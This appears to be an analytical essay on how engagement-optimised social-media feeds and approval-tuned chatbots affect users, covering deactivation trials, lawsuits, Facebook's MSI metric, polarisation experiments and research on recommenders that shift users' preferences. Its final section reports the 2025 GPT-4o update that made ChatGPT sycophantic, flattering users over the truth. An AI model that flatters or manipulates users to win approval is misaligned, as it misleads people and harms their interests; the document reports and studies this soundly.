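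These effects are small. With a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, a random person from the group that stayed away longer would score better than a random person from the other group about 51.7% of the time. The participants knew which group they were in and had agreed to leave for money, so expectations and self-selection may have affected the results. A meta-analysis by Lemahieu and colleagues (2025), which pooled ten trials of giving up social media, found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. The experiments are poor evidence that social media makes the average adult miserable, but better evidence against the idea that people who use it for several hours a week must benefit greatly from it. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people do not seem less happy when experimenters induce them to stop.

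Deactivation also removes the whole product, including messages from relatives, so it cannot show how much of any harm comes from tuning the feed for engagement.

### The dispute over adolescents

The debate about harm is most heated over teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s to smartphones and social media. Such a rise could have many causes, so his argument depends heavily on studies that can separate them.

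The strongest causal evidence is about college students. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that got it earlier and later. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use of social media rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against the explanation that unhappy children use social media more.

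Sceptics can point to a similar study by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which followed more than 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression later. A committee of the US National Academies (2023) concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments, mostly with young adults, and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch reply that this average mixes trials lasting several weeks with trials of a few days, in which people may still be missing their phones.

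The disagreement depends partly on whether average effects hide larger effects on a minority of users. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change for everyone may really be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Similarly, an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean a trivial effect on every teenager, or an effect of 0.5 on one in ten and none on the rest. Several platforms in their workshop often saw large differences between users of different ages and countries, while others thought that most ranking changes affected groups in much the same way. The disagreement also depends on whether studies of individuals can detect harm caused by changes in a whole group's behaviour. If a whole class now socialises online, a pupil who leaves may become lonelier, even if everyone would be happier had the class never moved online.

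The evidence seems most consistent with social media causing a small amount of harm on average and more to some adolescents, though researchers have not reliably established which ones. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of optimising for engagement. Facebook had no ranked news feed for most of the period that Braghieri and colleagues studied, so tuning a feed for clicks cannot explain most of the harm they found. Surveys of hours spent online do not separate the effects of ranking from those of messaging, losing sleep and giving up other activities.

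### What courts and regulators have found

American law shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post, so lawyers for people who say social media harmed them have challenged the design of the products instead. They argue that features such as autoplay lead to longer and less intentional use.

The first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she became addicted as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in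 July.

MLex, citing the plaintiff's lawyers, reports that the jury deliberated for nine days and split ten to two. Meta's share of each award was 70%. A California civil jury needs only nine votes out of twelve and has to find a claim more likely true than not, a much lower standard than scientists would set for a causal claim.

In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jury found that Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram", that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta knew or should have known that the design was likely to be dangerous to minors. It reached the same findings about YouTube. These findings concern harm to one person and what the companies should have foreseen. The jury did not have to decide how much of K.G.M.'s use came from ranking, autoplay or notifications, or whether such features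 leave the average user worse off.

The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms, Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports. That is a different wrong, because a company can mislead people about a product whatever metric it optimises.

Later cases ended before a jury could decide them. In July, a Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial, after settling with YouTube, TikTok and Snap (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In the second Los Angeles trial, two teenagers blamed the platforms for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Snap settled with them about a week after jury selection began, and the other companies had already settled (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles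 with two teens during trial*).

The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to terms with 47 states, ending a trial over teenage addiction, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if its competitors accept similar terms, says the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The agreement, which needed a court's approval, also restricts engagement directly, with daily time limits for children and fewer push notifications, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). An independent auditor will check compliance. These terms may do children good, but because the parties negotiated them, the settlement doesn't establish whether the old design caused harm.

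In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations breach the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large platforms. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. TikTok rejected the findings, which do not decide the outcome of the case. The Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so the Commission can find a breach without proving that the design has made anyone ill.

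The cases are therefore considerable evidence that companies built features that prolong use, and that they had reason to foresee the danger to some minors. One contested verdict supports the claim that such features substantially harmed a particular person. None of the cases measured how optimising for engagement affects users in general.

### Asking users what they want

If clicks are a poor guide to welfare, a platform can survey users instead. A small minority of users produces most of the engagement, but the platform can choose at random whom to ask about individual posts, so that minority has less influence on the results. Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020, when Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them worth their time.

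Users' survey answers depend heavily on the question. Platforms have found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales almost everyone answers four or five, so YouTube once offered choices running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose questions that serve their own interests. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Users may also find a single post worth their time but regret the evening they spent on the platform.

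Surveys about users' lives come closer to measuring welfare, but their results change very little when the ranking changes. In 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", a measure of exchanges between people that Stray and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. The share of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. But when Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, it found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users kept on the old one for six months. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced unfavourable comparisons with other people by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

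Large changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 4,900 completed questionnaires in each group, by the formula for retention tests. Most changes must have far smaller effects, given that five more weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.06. Detecting an effect of 0.006, a tenth of that size, would take about 340,000 questionnaires per group. Welfare surveys therefore help little with ordinary launch decisions, and a platform that finds no effect on well-being has learnt very little. Participants in the workshop had more success with narrow questions, such as whether teenagers had received unwanted contact from strangers.

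Stray and colleagues suggest asking users for a considered judgement instead. A platform could show users a summary of what they had watched over the past month, give them time to reflect, and ask how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies have used versions of this, called "the regret test". Reviewing a month of use would reveal overuse that a question about a single post misses, but not harms that users don't notice.

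Controls let people act on such judgements, such as by blocking a topic or asking to see less of something. They can work well when people use them. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used clicks on the small cross in the corner of each post to predict what users would dislike. When it added these predictions to its ranking, users' ratings of posts as worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But on most platforms only a few per cent of people use any control other than following an account. Some people also use controls strategically, for example by reporting posts they disagree with so that others won't see them.

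Low use of a setting doesn't mean that people are content with the default. When Meta let users choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default and let users bring them back. If most people had firm preferences and found the setting easy to change, the default would have made little difference. Meta's surveys found that young users considered it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings.

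Prompting people to use a control, or putting it on every post, can raise its use as much as tenfold. Some workshop participants hoped that an AI assistant would let users describe in ordinary language what they want from a feed. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

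## How optimisation changes the people and publishers it measures

A feed changes the people who use it. Someone who watches cycling videos every evening for a year may end up wanting a bicycle, and will then click on more cycling videos and rate them more highly. The people who write the posts change too, as they learn which ones the feed shows widely. Platforms that survey users or count their clicks treat what users want as independent of the platform, but they are scoring the feed on the behaviour of people it has already altered. If the score rises, the feed may have become better at meeting people's existing preferences, or it may have shifted those preferences towards what it shows.

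The goal at stake here is mainly users' welfare, since a change in what people want can suit the firm very well.

### What counts as an induced preference change

An *induced preference change* is a change in what people want that is caused by the system that measures their wants. Many changes in what a person clicks on are not induced preference changes. A music service may play someone more jazz after a month because it has discovered a taste she already had. A father may stop wanting a particular car seat after reading that it failed a crash test, but he wants his child to be safe as much as before. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another because she is full.

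Persuasion is harder to classify because it can change what someone cares about. Suppose a woman who finds opera dull asks a streaming service to help her understand it, and a year later she loves it. She would have welcomed the change beforehand and still welcomes it, knowing how it happened. Suppose also that a man installs an app for football scores, and after a year of watching its short videos he no longer has the patience for a whole match. He never asked for this change and might well object if he learned how it happened.

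Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, agree that forming a new belief or becoming full after a meal generally shouldn't count as a change in preference. They doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from beliefs and passing states in practice, because methods that use behaviour to infer what people want also pick up moods, beliefs and biases. They therefore use the broader term "cognitive state" for everything about a person that affects how they judge an outcome.

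By their definition, a system influences someone if that person's cognitive states develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. A boy's taste in music will change between thirteen and sixteen anyway, so the system's influence is only the difference between how his taste changed and how it would have changed without the system. Nobody can observe how it would have changed, though, and it is not obvious what "doing nothing" means for a feed, which has to show posts in some order.

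### Whose preferences should count

Engineers often describe a system that acts over time as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed *reward function* scores the result. The system's goal is to maximise the total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which the system's actions can change, and give each cognitive state its own reward function, R_θ. The same recommendation can then score well under one cognitive state and badly under another, so "the highest total" has no clear meaning until someone decides which cognitive states' reward functions to use.

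Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would become a conspiracy theorist who always wants more if he saw one. His original self rates the first one at −100, and his new self rates each later one at +100. Showing him one every period therefore scores −100 over one period, 0 over two and 100 over three, rising by 100 with each further period, while showing him none scores 0. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three periods ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks optimise a similar sum, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

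They compare eight rules for whose judgement should count, including these five:

| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any change is allowed if they end up approving |
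| The person at the start | The system should gain nothing by changing their later wants | They cannot change their mind |
| The person they would have become without the system | People change naturally | The system cannot help them do better than that |
| Every possible version of the person | No version ends up worse off | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Counting only what a person wants at the start can harm them, though it may look like the safest rule. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, even if he later loses interest for other reasons. The rule can also lead a system to change someone for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though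 he is unhappy.

Requiring every version of the person to agree avoids these outcomes, but in Bob's case it leaves the system nothing to do. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either rewards objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use invented scores, so they show that each rule can fail but don't establish how often it would. The researchers also observe that people generally manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it, and hope that AI systems could make similarly acceptable compromises.

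### Clickbait, habits and how far ahead a system plans

In this invented example, a platform chooses a user's feed for January, and that choice also affects how much the user clicks in February. The last two columns show how the user would rate the two months as a whole, based on their tastes in January and their tastes at the end of February.

| January's feed | Clicks in January | Clicks in February | Total clicks | Rating by January tastes | Rating by February tastes |
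|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Clickbait | 12 | 5 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Habit-forming | 8 | 15 | 23 | −4 | 8 |

A system that plans only for January chooses clickbait. One that plans for both months rejects clickbait, because disappointed users click less in February. It chooses the habit-forming feed, even though the ordinary feed is the best one by the user's January tastes. The habit-forming feed gets two fewer clicks than the ordinary one in January but five more in February. A survey at the end of February would support this choice, since by then the user rates the habit-forming feed at 8 and the ordinary one at 6.

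The same trade-off appears in Carroll and colleagues' analysis, where no planning horizon is safe against every kind of influence. Planning further ahead lets a system account for the later costs of clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring it, but it also gives the system time to influence users slowly and benefit from the change. For a simple class of cases, they prove that any system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change a user if the changed user would bring a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could.

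Habits are not always the best long-run strategy, however. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest runs down with use and recovers with rest. Let α be the speed at which the user's habit of visiting fades, β the strength with which good recommendations renew it, and p the share of visits on which the platform suggests a break instead of an item. From their equations, the long-run rate of visits is proportional to

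x(1 − xα/β), where x = 1/(1 − p).

If β is four times α, this comes to 0.75 with no breaks and 1 with a break on half of all visits. The user comes back a third more often but gets a third fewer recommendations. However, the platform is still maximising visits, and breaks raise the rate of visits only if β is more than twice α. If breaks would be good for the user but reduce visits, the platform has no reason to suggest them.

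Companies judge versions of a ranking model partly by their long-run effect on daily active users. This can select for versions that create habits in users, even when the model itself predicts only the next click or view, as many do.

Harm can also result when nothing in the system favours changing users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), which has three co-authors at Meta, models a recommender that never shows harmful items. Users who reject its recommendations look for something themselves and may find harmful items. The chance of harm is (1 − c)h, where c is the chance that the user clicks on a recommendation and h is the chance that what they find themselves is harmful.

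If the user's tastes are fixed, h is fixed too, and the recommendations that get the most clicks also do the least harm. With invented numbers, raising c from 60% to 80% while h stays at 10% halves the chance of harm, from 4% to 2%. But if the user's tastes drift towards whatever they click on, h can rise. Violent videos that break no rules might raise c to 80% and, over time, h to 30%, which would make the chance of harm 6%. A platform that checked only its own recommendations would find nothing wrong with them.

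### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Publishers adapt to a feed more deliberately than users do, because their income or votes may depend on it. Facebook gave them a new target in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its managers would aim to help people interact with friends and family rather than find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

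*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, reports that the company had a second motive, the fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. In a training video, an employee connected the two motives by saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

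The new measure, *meaningful social interactions* or MSI, gave points for what people did in response to a post. A like earned 1 point. A reaction such as an angry or laughing face, or a reshare without text, earned 5. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Here are two invented posts, before any multipliers, with the points in brackets:

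| Post | Likes | Reactions | Significant comments | Total actions | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a new baby | 100 (100) | 10 (50) | 4 (120) | 114 | 270 |
| Attack on a politician | 20 (20) | 40 (200) | 30 (900) | 90 | 1,120 |

The attack gets fewer responses than the photo, but it earns four times as many points because people argue about it. As Hagey and Horwitz describe the point system, a furious comment could earn as many points as a kind one.

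By the company's measures, the change was a success. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily active people had mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

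That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The publisher's posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

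Political parties reported similar pressure. According to Facebook researchers writing in April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

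Facebook's data scientists warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". They blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, which were especially likely to contain misinformation and violent content. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting the spread of posts to people who neither know nor follow the original author. The team later focused on a term called "downstream MSI", which boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares.

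Facebook reduced this term for political and health content in spring 2020, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but not to adopting it widely. Stepanov told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for well-being, and it was now a reason to refuse a change meant to protect users. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

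Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and the company had a team working to limit this.

Stone's reply is correct, but it addresses a broader claim than the one Facebook's researchers made. They said that the change had given publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. The evidence is testimony, and parties that run nasty campaigns may have a motive to blame an algorithm. But parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and Facebook's own data scientists believed them. Since the number of daily users improved, any loss fell on users and public debate.

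### Why A/B tests miss what publishers do

Both groups in an A/B test of a ranking read posts by the same publishers. Suppose that users rate their feeds out of 100 and the average under the old ranking is 70. The new ranking adds 0.5 points for those who get it, by picking slightly more appealing posts. If everyone had it, however, publishers would adapt by writing worse posts, which would take 10 points off every user's rating. If publishers adapt in proportion to f, the share of users with the new ranking, the average ratings are:

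- with the new ranking: 70 + 0.5 − 10f
- with the old ranking: 70 − 10f

| Situation | f | New ranking | Old ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 1% of users | 0.01 | 70.4 | 69.9 | +0.5 |
| After launch, with a 1% holdout | 0.99 | 60.6 | 60.1 | +0.5 |

The launch leaves users more than nine points worse off, but both comparisons show a gain of half a point because the publishers' response affects both groups in each comparison equally. Running the test for longer doesn't change this. Facebook's minimum integrity holdout could show how more clickbait affected the people who saw it, but not what publishers had learned from its success.

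A platform could instead change the ranking for a whole country or language, so that publishers and their readers all experience it together. But there are few countries to compare, and other events can affect the results. Hagey and Horwitz report that insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about social and political issues rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook introduced the new ranking during those months, so nobody can tell from this figure how much of the increase came from the ranking and how much from the conflict.

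The commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes ranking by engagement as a selection environment that rewards some messages, shows people what spreads, and gradually changes the information available to everyone. On this view, a feed could seriously damage public debate even if experiments find that it hardly changes individual readers' beliefs. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that the audience's feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. He bases this ranking on his own model of supply and demand, and the ordinary experiment that might test it compares the wrong groups.

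### Do click-maximising feeds make people more extreme?

The best-known claim about induced preference change comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm will tend to make users more extreme.

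This argument about incentives is sound if the system plans far enough ahead and extreme users are easier to predict, but it does not establish that existing feeds behave this way. A model optimised only for the next click is not rewarded for changing users. Extreme posts may also do well because some people already want them.

Some of the evidence supports that simpler explanation. Media Bias Detector's *examining media coverage of misinformation* cites research by Hosseinmardi and Watts, which found that people consume extreme content mainly because of their own choices. It also cites a later study in which only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X. As its title indicates, it traces the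 gap between the feed and users' stated values to tensions in how people engage.

By contrast, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking rewarded engagement and adapted to each user's politics. The ranking made audiences more polarised and increased their consumption of ideologically extreme items. This shows that the feedback loop can occur under experimental conditions, but real feeds contain much besides politics, and their users have other sources of information.

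The largest early tests on real feeds took place around the 2020 US election. In the three-month trial of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta, users' political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change, although they saw quite different political content. Reducing reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

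Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues object that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024). The comparison group's "normal" algorithm was therefore unusually cautious for part of the study. The objection mainly concerns how much misinformation people saw, but the changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes.

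A later experiment on X did change people's views, though not in the way Russell's argument predicts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which may mean some of its influence lasts.

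Neither switch affected party loyalty or *affective polarisation*, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news outlets, so the content alone could be expected to shift users to the right. If the algorithm had been making users more extreme in general, those on the left should have moved further left and affective polarisation should have risen.

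Researchers have also changed how prominently feeds show specific kinds of content without the platforms' cooperation, by using browser extensions that reorder a feed as it loads. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used this method on X with 1,256 participants in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

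People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that come within 0.2 degrees of zero. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but no such difference was detectable after the experiment. Seeing fewer or more of the posts did not significantly affect how often people visited, reposted or liked.

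Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Because a third of political posts were hostile, ranking by engagement could still spread hostility by favouring political posts in general.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election, with 9,386 participants. One ranking moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down, and another added news from 95 credible sources. Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows in two and a half years on the long-term trend in the United States.

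There was no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. The rise on X suggests that its ordinary ranking was not the best possible even for holding attention, at least on desktop computers, the only place the extension worked.

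These experiments are good evidence that what a feed shows can change how people feel about their opponents by a degree or two, but weak evidence for Russell's claim. None of them measured whether users became more predictable, and X's own algorithm did not increase polarisation. The experiments also changed what people read without affecting the people who write it. Stray and colleagues expect that if a platform used such a ranking for everyone, journalists and politicians would adapt and polarisation would fall further. Their experiment could not test this because publishers kept writing for the ordinary feeds.

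## Chatbots tuned on user approval

A chatbot writes every answer itself, and one round of training can change what it writes for hundreds of millions of people. There are no publishers who need months to learn what the system rewards. If users give flattering answers better ratings, training can make the chatbot more flattering within weeks. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to put flattering or agreeing with users ahead of the truth or the users' interests. The main goal here is users' welfare, though companies also count return visits because they want to keep their users.

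### How approval enters training and launches

Developers start with a model trained on a large amount of text and teach it to imitate good answers. They then train it further with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's training uses several reward signals to score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

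Developers learn what users like partly from people's comparisons of two answers, which they use to train reward models. They also collect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give while using the product. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that these ratings attract developers because they cost nothing, arrive continuously and reflect the satisfaction of actual customers. They also suit newer training methods, which can learn from a rating of a single answer.

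User approval also influences what a company decides to launch. OpenAI gives a promising new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product.

Tuning a chatbot on user approval resembles tuning a feed, because in both cases short-run signals determine what users see and which changes go out to everyone. But a feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write praise for one man's particular plan to leave his job and open a café. A thumbs-up expresses his approval more directly than a click on a headline does, but he may give it months before he finds out whether the advice was any good.

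A mistake is also harder to isolate in a chatbot than in a feed. Engineers can delete the click term from a feed's ranking formula and see the new order immediately. Training a chatbot spreads the influence of user approval across billions of parameters, so engineers have to retrain the model, give it new instructions or go back to an older version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, most ChatGPT users were using a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update to it over 24 and 25 April. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory from earlier conversations, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

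Changes that are harmless separately can do this because training rewards whichever answer has the highest total score. Suppose that someone asks about a poor business plan, and that the total is the main reward plus the predicted user approval multiplied by a weight. With invented numbers:

| Answer | Main reward | Predicted approval | Total, weight 0.3 | Total, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
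| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

If two changes each add 0.3 to the weight, the candid answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone, but combining both changes makes the flattering answer score higher.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

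Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI added instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May was more cautious, describing several changes that may each have contributed and saying that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs signal. User feedback is a plausible cause, and OpenAI knows better than anyone what went into the update, but it has not published a measurement of how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

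OpenAI also changed how it approves launches. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users choose to try new versions early, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B test results are good. OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, which should help with bad advice only if users later realise it was bad.

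### Return visits and the version OpenAI restored

Seven months later Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Engineers had made many candidates for the update. According to four employees, one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

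The employees described stronger warnings than OpenAI did. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for, and that it sees return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Time spent would be a poor measure for a product that is supposed to save time. But return visits can also mislead, because people return to habits they would rather not have, as in the model of a user with two selves.

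In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with the less validating GPT-5. That October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If flattery brings people back, as it apparently did in April, teams trying to meet such a goal will have a reason to tolerate it, even though the goal doesn't require anyone to make the chatbot more flattering.

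In June 2026 a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI over features including its chatbot's agreeable tone (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company works to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependence. These are claims the states still have to prove, so the suits add little evidence to the employees' account, which suggests a less deliberate process in which the company chose the version that did best in its tests.

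### Did the harm appear quickly?

The proxy rose and users suffered, but the harm was obvious almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days. This seems to contradict the idea that this kind of harm appears late. One reason it was noticed so quickly is that a single absurd answer is enough to reveal extreme flattery, and users can post it online. The harm from a feed is harder to notice because no single post shows that people will use the feed less in two years.

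However, OpenAI withdrew only the most extreme version. It restored the version it had released in late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The March version therefore remained the default until August, more than four months after its release. OpenAI's leaders had begun receiving emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

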